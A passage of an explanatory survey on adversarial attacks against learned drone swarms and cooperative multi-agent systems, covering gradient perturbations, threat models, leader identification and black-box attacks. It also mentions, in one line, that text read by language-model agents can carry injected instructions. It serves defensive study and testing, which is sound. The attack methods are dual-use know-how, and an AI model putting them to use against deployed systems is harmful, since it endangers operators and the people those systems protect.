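# Adversarial machine learning against swarms and cooperative autonomous systems: attacks and defences

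## How learned swarms work and how neural networks are deceived

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that deliberately make a learned system fail, and of defences against them. Most early work dealt with single neural networks, typically image classifiers. Groups of machines that run such networks have the same vulnerabilities, and have others because the machines depend on one another's output.

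A swarm is a large group of fairly simple machines that coordinate through local sensing and messages, without a central controller. *Security in Swarm Robotics* (Laing, Ng and colleagues, 2016) lists the usual criteria, which come from the roboticist Erol Şahin: the robots act without human intervention, there are many of them, they fall into a few groups of identical machines, each is weak or inefficient alone, and each senses and communicates only over short distances. A cooperative autonomous system is any group of self-directing machines or programs that share a task, so the term also includes connected cars and teams of software agents. A member is one robot, vehicle or program in the group, though papers usually use the word "agent".

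### A drone team and a group of cars

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit*, trained small drones to chase and surround another drone, the evader, among obstacles. They then tested two pursuers against one evader outdoors. Each pursuer carries a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. Software turns the scan into a coarse grid around the drone, with one layer for nearby obstacles and another for where the evader and the teammates will probably be next. A neural network converts this grid and the drone's own motion into a velocity command ten times a second. This network is the policy, the rule that maps a swarm member's observations to an action. A separate network predicts the evader's path.

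The pursuers exchange conventional radio messages giving their position and velocity. They learn task allocation, which Laing and colleagues count among the typical swarm tasks, through training. No rule specifies who goes left and who goes right, yet in simulation four pursuers spread over wider angles than three. Cooperation is essential, since in an arena without obstacles one pursuer never caught an evader twice its speed, while two always did.

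Cars cooperate mainly to see better. Shared sensor data extends their range and fills in what a truck or a building hides, as *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) explains. A car could send its raw scan, which takes a lot of bandwidth, or a list of detected objects, which is compact but loses information. The mainstream compromise, according to *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (2025), is to send features, the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes while turning the scan into detections.

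Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe such a system in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*. Car $i$ runs a network $F$ on its scan $x_i$ and broadcasts the result, $m_i = F(x_i)$. Each receiver feeds all the messages into a second network, $G(m_1, \dots, m_N)$, which outputs boxes around the objects on the road. Perception and the messages are both learned. This matters for defence because an engineer can check a reported position against a map, but a grid of feature values has no plain meaning to check.

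### The standard decision model

Researchers describe both kinds of team with the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it piece by piece. With the drones filled in, the pieces are:

- The members, numbered 1 to $n$: the pursuers.
- The state $s$: the true position and motion of everything in the arena. No member has direct access to it.
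- An action $a_i$ for each member: two numbers that set a velocity.
- A transition rule $T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$: the probability of the next state, given the present one and everybody's actions together.
- An observation $o_i$ for each member, drawn from a probability rule that depends on the state: 12 numbers about the drone's own motion and 1,440 grid values.
- One reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ for the whole team: higher for closing in, spreading out and keeping clear of obstacles, with a bonus for capture.
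- A time limit, or a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Each member $i$ chooses its action $a_i$ using a policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, where $h_i$ is the history of what it has observed and done. The goal is to find the set of policies with the highest expected total of discounted shared rewards. Finding the exact optimum is infeasible for any realistic case (Amato describes the complexity as "essentially doubly exponential"), so engineers approximate it by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Training several policies together in this way is called multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL).

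*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes centralised training with decentralised execution as the dominant approach in cooperative MARL. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) also calls it dominant, and lists autonomous vehicles and multi-drone systems among its uses. Training can draw on any information in the simulator. The drone team used a common version with two networks. The policy receives only a member's own observation, while the critic receives the full state and estimates how much reward is still to come. These estimates guide updates to the policy. At deployment the critic is dropped, and every pursuer flies with its own copy of the same policy network.

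The only network that had access to the true state is therefore absent in flight. The policy that remains relies entirely on its observations, which in training were accurate apart from some random noise. Li, Zhou and colleagues added Gaussian noise in training so that the policy would work with real sensors, but random noise prepares a policy poorly for an attacker.

### How a small change deceives a network

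Training a network means adjusting its weights $\theta$ to reduce a loss $J$, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which changing each weight increases the loss, and training moves the weights the opposite way. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed, take the gradient with respect to the input $x$, and change the input so that the loss rises. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, call gradient attacks the greatest threat in the white-box setting, where the attacker can read the model. In the black-box setting, the attacker doesn't have the weights and must attack without them.

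A limit on the size of the change keeps the attack inconspicuous. The usual limit is a budget $\varepsilon$ on every single input value, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation. Under that limit, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)).$$

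The attack changes every input value by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss. For a classifier, $y$ is the correct label, but a policy has none. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) therefore uses the policy's preferred action as $y$ and changes the input to raise the loss for that action.

In a toy example, a drone chooses between left and right. Its policy multiplies four readings, each between 0 and 1, by fixed weights and adds the products. The sum $D$ is the score for left minus the score for right, so the drone turns left when $D$ is positive. The attacker has a budget of 0.05.

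| Reading | Weight | Honest | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle closeness, right | +0.8 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Obstacle closeness, left | −0.7 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Target signal, left | +0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Target signal, right | −0.6 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| **Sum $D$** | | **+0.11** | **−0.02** |

With the usual loss for this choice, $J = \log(1 + e^{-D})$, the gradient at the unaltered input is the weights multiplied by about −0.47, so its signs are minus, plus, minus, plus. The attacker shifts each input value by 0.05 in the direction of the matching sign. This lowers $D$ by 0.05 × (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.6) = 0.13, and the drone turns right.

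Random noise of the same size is much less likely to flip the decision. If each of the four readings moves by 0.05 in a random direction, only one of the 16 possible combinations flips it, and the attacker can use the gradient to find that combination. The attack's advantage over noise grows quickly with the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues show that in a linear model with $n$ inputs and average weight size $m$, the attack shifts the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. At the toy example's average weight of 0.65, a drone with 1,452 inputs would face a shift of about 47, compared with 0.13 in the toy example. Unaltered readings push the sum in both directions and partly cancel, while the attacker's changes all push it the same way. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply, and their one-step attack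 fooled a wide range of them.

For curved networks a stronger version takes several small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{\varepsilon}\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y))\right\}.$$

The clipping pulls every value back to within $\varepsilon$ of the original and into the range of valid inputs. In the toy case with $\alpha = 0.03$, the first step reduces $D$ to 0.032, which still means "left". The second step would bring the total change in each reading to 0.06, but clipping limits it to 0.05, and $D$ falls to −0.02 as before. This method is projected gradient descent (PGD), for which later work usually cites Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Most experiments on observation attacks use it.

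In 2017, Huang and colleagues used only the one-step method to attack policies for four Atari games, trained with three different algorithms. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases. That budget is about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

### What a group adds

If an attacker fools one member of a swarm, whether through its sensors, its messages or some other route, how far the error spreads depends on how the others combine information. In the drone team, if any pursuer observes the evader, all of them receive the evader's position. Li, Zhou and colleagues described this rule as a simplification that let them test coordination by itself, and it is sensible for honest members. But it also passes a single false sighting to every member at full strength. If each of ten members had an independent 2% chance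 of reporting a phantom evader, the team would have an 18% chance of chasing one. Averaging reduces the effect of a single error, since one bad value among $N$ has a weight of only $1/N$.

Errors can also persist after an attack ends. When no pursuer observes the evader, the drones' prediction network takes its own previous prediction as the current position, so a false track can continue. A drone that has turned the wrong way will also be out of position a second later, even if its sensors are accurate again. For this reason, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure robustness and resilience separately. Robustness is the reward a team collects during a disturbance, and resilience is the reward it collects when it starts from the disturbed state after the disturbance has stopped. Under severe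 disturbances, they found only a weak correlation between the two.

Coordination also requires swarm members to perceive the same situation. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) gives the example of two agents that must intercept a moving target together. If small perturbations shift the target to a different place for each agent, they may fail even though each moves reasonably towards the target it perceives. Similarly, if the toy drone was meant to close the left side of a pincer while its partner closed the right, the flip sends both right and leaves the left open. The attack has not affected the partner, and a right turn would look unremarkable in a test of one drone alone.

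When every member of a swarm runs the same network, an attacker who captures one member has the weights of all of them, and any input that fools one will fool another in the same situation. Some evidence suggests that giving members different networks offers protection. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations made for one policy still hurt others trained on the same task, though less. Tu and colleagues tested an attack on feature messages, built on a substitute network with the same design and training data as the victim's. It lowered the detection score only from 82.2 to 81.3 out of 100. The score fell to 72.5 once they had used intercepted messages to train the substitute to produce similar features.

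Unfortunately, the mismatch that blocks the attacker also disrupts feature sharing between partners, which assumes that all vehicles run an identical feature network. *SimBEV2X* (2026) notes that performance drops sharply when they do not. Designers have more freedom with control policies. Across 82,620 experiments, Li, Mao and colleagues found that sharing one policy often reduced cooperation, robustness and resilience. The harm was clearest where members had different jobs, and they still recommend sharing for interchangeable members. Most swarms consist of interchangeable members, so their designers will mostly have to accept the shared weakness and defend against it by other means.

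### How far redundancy helps

Proponents of swarms have always argued that numbers make them hard to break. Laing and colleagues count this among the attractions of swarms because many members collect the same data, no single member is critical, and there is no central point to disable.

Tu and colleagues' results for cars support this, within limits. With two vehicles, one of them hostile, a white-box attack on the messages cut the detection score from 82 to 8. With one attacker among six vehicles, the score fell only from 93 to 76, because the honest vehicles' messages outweighed the attacker's. The protection depends on the ratio of honest vehicles to attackers. When three of the six vehicles were attackers and coordinated their perturbations, the score fell to 35. The protection also depends on the fusion network. With a cruder network that averaged the features, a single attacker cut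 the score from 92 to 42.

For physical swarms, the best-known challenge comes from Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*. They had ten small robots travel as a flock towards an infrared beacon, disabled one or two on the way, and timed how long the flock took to leave the failed robots behind.

| Failure | Mean time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 328 s |
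| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with dead motors, still signalling | 879 s |
| Two robots with dead motors, still signalling | 1,279 s; only 6 of 10 runs reached the beacon |

The flock steers round a robot that has failed completely, but a robot that cannot move and still flashes its infrared signal counts as a neighbour, so the others keep turning back towards it. Adding robots does not solve this, because a larger flock is slower and wider, so it needs longer to get clear, and more of its members fail per hour. In Bjerknes and Winfield's model, the reliability of a 40-robot swarm is only about one half when there is one failure per robot every eight hours. That figure assumes that every failure is of the worst kind and extrapolates from trials with ten robots, so the fall in reliability as swarms grow is more trustworthy than the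 exact number.

These robots followed simple hand-written rules, and their faults were accidental. An attacker would do more harm by choosing which part of a robot fails. A deceived or hijacked robot is much more like one whose motors have failed than one that has failed completely, because it stays in the group, keeps transmitting, and the others keep responding to it. Engineers call a member Byzantine if it may behave or report in any way, through fault or malice. Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that large swarms need an active way of dealing with failed or rogue units, something like an immune response. Work on this continues even for ordinary wear, which at least gives some warning. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes repairing robots before gradual faults become failures, and in almost all its tests this worked at least as well as waiting for them to fail.

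## Describing the attacker: points of entry, knowledge and aims

Accidental faults occur more or less at random, but an attacker chooses which member of the swarm to target, when and how. Attackers also differ widely, so anyone protecting a swarm has to decide which of them to prepare for. A threat model is a written statement of what the attacker can access, knows and wants. Without one, the claim that a swarm is robust has no definite meaning. The six cars that Tu and colleagues tested coped fairly well with one hostile member but badly with three, so whether they count as safe depends on how many hostile members the engineer assumes.

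Suppose a coastguard sends ten small drones to search a coast for a smugglers' boat. Each drone has a camera, a satellite-positioning receiver and a copy of the same policy network. The drones report by radio, to one another and to an operator on shore, where they are, what they have sighted and which inlets they have searched. The smugglers want the search to fail, or at least to take long enough for them to unload.

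### What is peculiar to swarms

In *Security Challenges for Swarm Robotics*, Higgins, Tomlinson and Martin (2008) warned that developers of earlier technologies had often left security until late, when adding it was sometimes expensive, and argued for addressing it while swarm robotics was still new. Their *Threats to the Swarm* (2009) compared swarms with related technologies and singled out unusual communication channels, special concepts of identity, and emergent behaviour that an intruder could modify.

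All of these matter to the coastguard. If a drone has learned to turn towards whatever its neighbour turns towards, the neighbour's movement acts as a message that encryption can't protect. Because the drones are interchangeable, they may need to verify only that a message came from "one of ours", which helps an attacker who plants an eleventh drone or makes one drone pose as several. The search pattern emerges from many local decisions, so the operator has no master plan to compare it with if an intruder has altered it. Learning makes the pattern even harder to check, because the local rules exist only as network weights.

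### Points of entry

The smugglers' easiest option is to change the surroundings rather than the drones, by painting the boat, covering it or floating decoys. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023) call a strong change to a small part of the image a patch attack, and judge it easier to carry out than other changes to what a network observes. An attacker with its own machine can also mislead a policy through that machine's movements alone, as *Adversarial Policies* (2019) showed with simulated humanoid robots.

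Sensors are the next point of entry. Altering a camera's digital output requires software access to the drone, but jamming or faking positioning signals requires only a transmitter.

An attacker may control a member of the team, either by hijacking a real drone or by planting a false one. A hijacked drone holds valid cryptographic keys and the network weights, which a planted drone lacks unless the attacker has stolen them. A hijack can also be partial, as when the attacker interferes only with the motors, so that the drone chooses the right course but doesn't follow it.

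Standen and colleagues distinguish two ways to attack through messages. Altering a message in transit is harder, because the attacker has to intercept it, but the receiver treats it as coming from a trusted member. Making up a new message is easier, but such messages are probably easier to filter out. They also point out that the usual limits on the size of a perturbation may not apply, because people often cannot read learned messages, so an attacker could replace one entirely without anyone noticing. An attacker can also use gradients to find the messages, the victim and the moments most susceptible to attack, as Standen, Kim and Szabo do in *Finding the Weakest Link*.

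Finally, the attacker may reach the network before take-off by poisoning the training data or tampering with a model update. If the coastguard retrains on footage from each mission, the smugglers can partly influence training through what they let the drones film. In a team of language-model agents, any text a member reads is a point of entry, because it may contain injected instructions.

### A taxonomy of routes, knowledge and aims

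In a 2023 preprint of their survey, later published in *ACM Computing Surveys* (2025), Standen and colleagues narrowed about 350 papers to 57. They sorted the attacks by route (which they call the "attack vector"), by the information the attacks use and by objective.

| Attack vector | What the attacker changes | Example in the drone team |
|---|---|---|
| Action perturbation | The action a member carries out | Tampered motors carry a drone past an inlet |
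| Observation perturbation | What a member observes | A faked position puts a drone 500 m off course |
| Communication perturbation | A message in transit | "Not searched" becomes "searched" |
| Malicious communications | Nothing that exists; the attacker sends a new message | A planted transmitter reports a boat far out at sea |
| Natural adversarial examples | The situation, through the attacker's own ordinary actions | A second boat speeds off and draws the drones away |

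Most of the research had focused on attacks through observations. Only two papers covered each of the two message routes, although the survey suggests that altering messages may be easier in practice than altering observations.

The preprint adds a third level of attacker knowledge to the usual white-box and black-box levels. An attacker at this level has no information and relies on changes that cause errors in many networks, such as a rotated camera or shifted colours.

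The objectives fall into four kinds. An untargeted attack is meant to cause any change in behaviour, while a targeted attack is meant to cause a specific action. A state-based attack steers the victim towards a chosen situation, and a reward-based attack lowers the victim's reward or raises the attacker's. In the coastguard example, luring the drones to the wrong bay is state-based. Causing failure is reward-based, as is causing delay if the reward depends on time. A threat model for a real swarm also has to include spying and poisoning, which these categories leave out. Standen and colleagues define an attack as manipulation that makes the victim perform worse, which excludes spying, and they cover only attacks on systems that have finished training, which excludes poisoning.

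The survey also explains why the standard decision model needs changing. In a Dec-POMDP everyone shares one reward, which leaves no room for an opponent. Standen and colleagues start instead from a partially observable stochastic game, where each participant has its own reward, and add the attack. Member $i$ should receive observation $o_i$, but actually receives

$$o_i' = \begin{cases} v_i\big(o_i, \Delta_i, \Sigma_i(s)\big) & \text{if } \Theta_i(s) \le \alpha \\ o_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

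Here $v_i$ is the attacker's alteration and $\Delta_i$ is its magnitude, the largest change to any single value. The scope $\Sigma_i(s)$ is the set of values the attacker alters in state $s$. Whether the attack happens in that state depends on how the tempo $\Theta_i(s)$ compares with a threshold $\alpha$.

For a painted boat, the scope is the pixels that show the boat, the magnitude is how much paint can change them, and the attack happens whenever the boat is in view. A faked satellite position changes only two or three numbers, but it may change them by a lot, and the smugglers choose when. The budget $\varepsilon$ that most experiments report covers only the magnitude. Tempo is listed separately because the first attacks on game-playing policies altered every frame, while later ones were effective with fewer altered frames.

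### What an observer can learn by watching

The smugglers can also sit on a cliff and film. The coastguard may never notice, and the film supplies knowledge for every other attack.

Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues (2024), in *Swarm Characteristics Classification Using Neural Networks*, simulated an attacking swarm that chased a group of unarmed defenders across a plane. The attackers followed one of four tactics, which differed in whether members communicated to divide the targets among themselves or each went for the nearest, and in whether they steered at a target's present position or at a point where they would intercept it. Neural networks that received only the attackers' positions and velocities identified the tactic with 97% accuracy from 20 time steps, compared with 25% for random guessing, and with 80% accuracy under 50% measurement noise.

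The result is less surprising given the simulated tracks, in which a swarm that divides its targets starts to spread out early, while one that cannot divide them heads for the closest defender. The classifier also had an easier job than a real observer would. All the attackers in a swarm used the same tactic throughout, the classifier had seen all four tactics in training, and it received complete tracks. It would give a swarm using a fifth tactic one of the four existing labels.

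An observer can learn more by provoking the swarm. In *Swarm Characteristic Classification using Robust Neural Networks with Optimized Controllable Inputs*, Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues (2025) computed paths for the defenders that would provoke the most revealing reactions. They tested each set of paths against four tactics and added up the percentages that the network gave to the correct tactic each time, so a perfect score was 400. In one simulated engagement the best paths scored 399. Defenders that flew straight at the swarm generally learned least, probably because the attackers hardly had to turn. Even without optimised paths, a network trained on varied numbers of defenders was 75–94% accurate when only two to five defenders faced ten attackers.

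These researchers meant their method for defence against hostile swarms, but the smugglers could use it too. If they can tell that the drones divide the coast among themselves, they can expect each inlet to get one visit. They can then move the boat into an inlet that a drone has just left, without needing an adversarial example.

Watching a swarm can also reveal which member matters most. In many formations the other robots follow a leader that has the route, so disabling the leader can stop the mission. Zheng, Panerati and colleagues (2019), in *An Adversarial Approach to Private Flocking in Mobile Robot Teams*, simulated nine drones with one leader. A neural network given five seconds of every drone's positions identified the leader with 86.9% accuracy when the flock used hand-tuned settings. Zheng and colleagues then used a genetic algorithm, which improves solutions by mixing and mutating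 the best ones, to find control settings that made the flock fly well and the leader hard to identify, while the network kept retraining on the new flights. The resulting flocks flew well and hid their leaders better, though they tended to be slightly slower and less smooth. Leaders were harder to hide on routes made of straight lines.

Deka, Luo and colleagues (2021) used learned policies instead of tuned controllers in *Hiding Leader's Identity in Leader-Follower Navigation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They first trained a simulated team without trying to hide its leader, and an observer network identified the leader with 99% accuracy. Then they trained a new team with a penalty for every time step at which the network identified the leader correctly. The new leader travelled inside the group, sometimes behind a follower, and the network failed to identify it in most cases.

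Deka and colleagues also showed videos to people, about 30 for each method, and their camouflage lowered the viewers' accuracy and confidence. The controller from Zheng and colleagues was much less effective against people, who were better at identifying its leader than the leader of a learned team that was not trying to hide anything. A leader hidden from one observer may therefore be obvious to another. This may also be true of Deka and colleagues' method, since the observer network was never retrained on the camouflaged motion.

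Neither method was tested against an observer that disturbs the swarm to see how it reacts. In *On Swarm Leader Identification using Probing Policies*, Bachoumas and Artemiadis (2025) trained a hostile robot to drive into a moving swarm and identify the leader from the robots' reactions. An estimator starts by giving every robot the same probability of being the leader, then updates these probabilities according to how the prober has divided its attention among the robots. After training on swarms of 15, the prober identified the leader in 75.8% of 1,000 simulated trials with 19 robots, and in 70.7% when the swarm moved faster. Guessing would succeed about 5% of the time. Picking the robot in front would be unreliable, because the leader's controller kept it close to the average position of its followers. The prober also found the leader in demonstrations with seven wheeled robots in an indoor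 arena.

Bachoumas and Artemiadis suggest training swarms against the prober so that they learn to react without revealing the leader. That seems the right next test for any camouflage. Removing the leader helps only partly because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, leaderless formations still commonly have only a few robots that receive outside commands and pass them on. An attacker would want to find those robots too. In the coastguard's team, the target would be whichever drone relays the operator's instructions.

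### A worked threat model

The coastguard can now write its threat model as a table in which each row describes one attacker to test against. The figures below are invented, but a real table needs figures this specific, because a test against "some jamming" is too vague to reproduce.

| Point of entry | What the attacker can do, at most | What the attacker knows | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
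| Surroundings | Repaint the boat and float three decoys | Nothing about the network | Misdirection: drones pass over the boat |
| Sensors | Fake satellite positions within 2 km for ten minutes | The type of receiver | Delay: two more hours to unload |
| Messages | Record all radio traffic and send 50 false messages a minute, without valid keys | The message format | Misdirection: drones skip the right inlet |
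| Hijacked member | Control one drone completely, including its keys | All the weights, since the ten networks are identical | Failure: the team never finds the boat |
| Training and updates | Influence 1% of the training images | The general design, not the weights | A backdoor: the network ignores boats with a certain marking |
| Observation from shore | Film the drones on every mission | Their movements only | Spying: which inlet comes next |

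Two more entries belong underneath. One is a measure of success, applied to each row separately, for example that the team finds the boat within three hours in 95 of 100 simulated searches. The other is a list of what the model leaves out, such as gunfire or a corrupt operator, so that nobody later assumes an untested attack is harmless.

Suppose the coast has 100 inlets, ten for each drone, and the team crosses off an inlet as soon as any drone reports searching it. A faulty drone that wrongly reports its own ten inlets as searched has a one in ten chance of hiding the boat. A hijacked drone needs only one false report, about the inlet where the boat is, and if it sends that report at the start, the boat escapes every time. Testing only for random faults would therefore underestimate the danger tenfold.

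The coastguard could require reports from two different drones before crossing off an inlet. A single hijacked drone could then no longer hide the boat by lying, but a full search would take 200 visits instead of 100. The rule fails if two drones are hijacked, or if one drone can pose as two, so it depends on the question of identity that Higgins and colleagues raised in 2009. The whole defence also depends on the table's assumption that only one drone is hijacked, and the coastguard should be able to justify that assumption.

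### Deployments and incidents as of late 2026

There is little published evidence of learned swarms working outside a simulator. Peltier and colleagues found no open data on real swarms that suited their study. Recordings from one live exercise, the Service Academies Swarm Challenge, covered only about ten engagements, some of which involved vehicle failures and communication problems. In their 2026 experiments, Li, Zhou and colleagues flew two learned pursuers outdoors, far too few to be a swarm.

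Single autonomous weapons are further along in development than swarms. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported in September that a Swedish drone had chosen and bombed a target itself, using a map drawn by a human. This is evidence about one drone and does not establish that learned swarms are in service.

The best-documented weakness in real drone fleets is ordinary software. *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a presentation by the security researcher Nick Aleks about flaws in MAVLink, a communication protocol used by the autopilot programs PX4 and ArduPilot and by some commercial and military drones. Aleks also described how an attacker could infect one drone and use it to reach the other drones or the control station, which already trust it to some degree. None of this involves deceiving a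 neural network, and Aleks was not reporting an actual attack.

None of the studies and reports named in this section documents a confirmed adversarial-machine-learning attack on a swarm in service. None of them is an investigation of incidents, so this is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, and they cannot show how real incidents divide between jamming, spoofing and software flaws. Operators would also have trouble recognising such an attack, because a drone's log would look much the same whether the boat it missed was specially painted or ordinary.

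The coastguard should begin with the software, even if adversarial machine learning is its main worry. The smugglers could use a flaw in the radio protocol to hijack a drone, which contains the weights they need for a white-box attack on the other nine.

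## Testing against disturbed sensor readings

To test a team against disturbed readings, a defender runs it in a simulator, alters what one or more members observe, and compares the results with undisturbed runs. The simulated attacker may have anything from the full network weights to no information. Starting with the strongest attacker makes sense because the defender already has the weights.

A team can fail even when nobody is attacking it, so a tester who doesn't look for failures in undisturbed runs may blame the attacker for ones that would have happened anyway. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) presents a method for finding starting positions where such failures are likely. It suits teams whose members use networks to estimate how much reward will follow each action. All members trained on one shared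 reward, so their estimates for the same situation should roughly agree. If one member's estimate is 100 and another's is 20, the method selects that starting position for a full run. In most configurations across four benchmark environments, this exposed more failures than random testing or a genetic algorithm did without it. The method compares estimates only at the start of a run, so it misses disagreements that develop later.

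### An attacker who has the weights

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) published what they believed was the first study of attacks on teams trained to cooperate, *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their team of five units fought battles in StarCraft II, a strategy game that researchers often use as a benchmark. The attacker could alter the 96 numbers that one unit observed.

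An obvious approach is to make the victim take whichever action its own network rates lowest. But that action may not be the one that harms the team most, and the harm may only appear many steps later. Lin and colleagues therefore split the attack into two steps:

1. Find the harmful actions. The attacker keeps the other four policies fixed and trains a new policy for the victim by trial and error, with the aim of minimising the team's reward. A penalty discourages actions that the victim rates far below its preferred one, because perturbations rarely produce them.
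2. Induce those actions. At each time step, the attacker uses gradients to alter the victim's observation until its original network chooses the harmful action. Changing one number tended to move the scores of all actions in the same direction, so the attack changes two at a time.

The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%. Its reward fell from 20 to 9.4, about as low as when the attacker controlled the victim's actions directly. The victim left its team at the start, hid until the others were nearly defeated, and then walked towards the enemy.

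Much of this fragility came from the scenario, in which the team could rarely win with only four useful units. When the victim acted at random, the team won only 3.4% of its battles. The perturbations were also larger than the word "small" suggests. They totalled 8.3 on average, over inputs that range from −1 to 1, and the attack increased its step size whenever a smaller one failed.

The training algorithm also affects robustness. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) cut the win rates of teams trained with two common algorithms, QMIX and MAPPO, from 100% to below 15%. The MAPPO teams were more robust to altered observations, although members of both kinds of team carried networks with the same structure. Guo and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the central network, which is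 used only during training.

Attacks have also improved. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attack on one unit in the same five-unit scenario. It lowered the team's reward more than each of six other attack methods did, including one designed for cooperative teams. Withstanding the 2020 attack is therefore weak evidence that a team is robust today.

Testers also have to measure an attack's effect on safety, not only on reward. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked teams that had learned to collect reward while keeping a separate safety cost, such as a count of dangerous states, below a limit. Their attack searches for actions by some members that would raise this cost even if the honest members did their best to compensate. It then perturbs the observations of the members it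 targets so that they take those actions.

When an attack deceived three of the six members in a simulated robot-hand task, one team's safety cost rose from 0 to 21.4, while its reward was 627, slightly above the undisturbed 619. Random noise with the same budget left the safety cost at zero. This team would therefore have passed a test that measured only reward, or one that used only random noise. With two or three deceived members, the attack was strongest at a budget of about 0.06 rather than at the largest budget, so a tester should try several.

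### An attacker who copies the policy

An attacker without the weights can train a substitute model, as Tu and colleagues did for feature messages. To copy a policy, the attacker records the members' observations and actions, then trains a network to predict the actions from the observations. The smugglers could not do this from film alone, because film shows what the drones do but not the inputs to their networks.

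*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference, combines substitute networks with an adaptive choice of victim. Earlier attacks usually deceived the same member throughout or perturbed every member. At each time step, this attack uses a learned policy to pick the member whose mistake would harm the team most, then the worst action for that member. A substitute network supplies the gradients for a perturbation that should make the member take that action.

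Chen and colleagues tested the adaptive attack in eight environments. It cut the team's win rate to zero in the four games where the team had fewer than ten members. In two larger StarCraft battles, it cut the win rate from 100% to 22% and from 94% to 28%. Noise on every member's observations did slightly more damage in those two battles, cutting the win rates to 16% and 23%, but the noise was more than twice as large. Teams given adversarial training did little better against the adaptive attack, still winning none of the small games and raising their win rates in the two larger battles only to 24% and 29%.

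The adaptive attack was also harder to detect than noise. Chen and colleagues tested a detector that looks for abnormal actions and graded it with the F1 score, which is 1 when a detector misses no attacks and raises no false alarms. It scored 0.82 to 0.92 against noise on every member, but only 0.36 to 0.71 against the adaptive attack.

The paper calls this a strict black-box setting, but the term means only that the attacker has no access to the networks. To train the selection policy, the attacker needs practice runs with the real team, the full state of the environment and the team's reward. It can also control the victim's actions directly while preparing. The coastguard has all of this in its simulator but the smugglers have none of it, so the attack is more useful to the coastguard as a stress test than as a forecast of what the smugglers will do.

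### An attacker who knows nothing about the policy

Andam and colleagues asked how much harm an attacker can do without enough information to build a substitute. They studied one attacker who can read and alter the members' observations but never sees their actions, and another who can alter the observations but not read them. Both know how many members there are, how many numbers each observes, and the valid range of those numbers.

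The method for the attacker who can read observations is called Misalign, and it relies on the overlap between what members observe. If nine of the coastguard's drones have readings that put a boat near the northern headland, the tenth drone's readings probably do too. The attacker records observations and trains a network $f_\theta$ to predict each member's observation $o_i$ from everyone else's, written $o_{-i}$. Training minimises the average squared error over the $n$ members:

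$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{o}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\| f_\theta(o_{-i}) - o_i \right\|_2^2 .$$

The attack then keeps this network fixed and uses projected gradient descent to find perturbations within the budget $\varepsilon$ that maximise the error. This makes each member's observation as inconsistent as possible with the others'.

This disrupts the shared view of the situation that coordination depends on. In StarCraft, units often win by all firing at the weakest enemy. If small changes to the health readings make a different enemy look weakest to each unit, they spread their fire and may kill none. However, the prediction network has no information about which readings the policies use, so the attack may use part of its budget on readings that affect no decision, and only experiments can show how much that matters.

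### Orthogonal errors for an attacker who sees nothing

An attacker who cannot read the observations has no error to maximise. For this case, Andam and colleagues suggest giving each member a fixed pattern of errors that is orthogonal to every other member's. Two patterns are orthogonal if multiplying them number by number and adding the products gives zero.

Suppose three drones must surround a boat, and each receives the same four readings of the boat's signal strength, taken at inlets A, B, C and D. Each drone flies to the inlet with the strongest signal. The attacker's budget is 0.1, and the signs show each drone's error pattern.

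| | A | B | C | D | Flies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.57 | C |
| Drone 1 (+ − + −) | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.47 | C |
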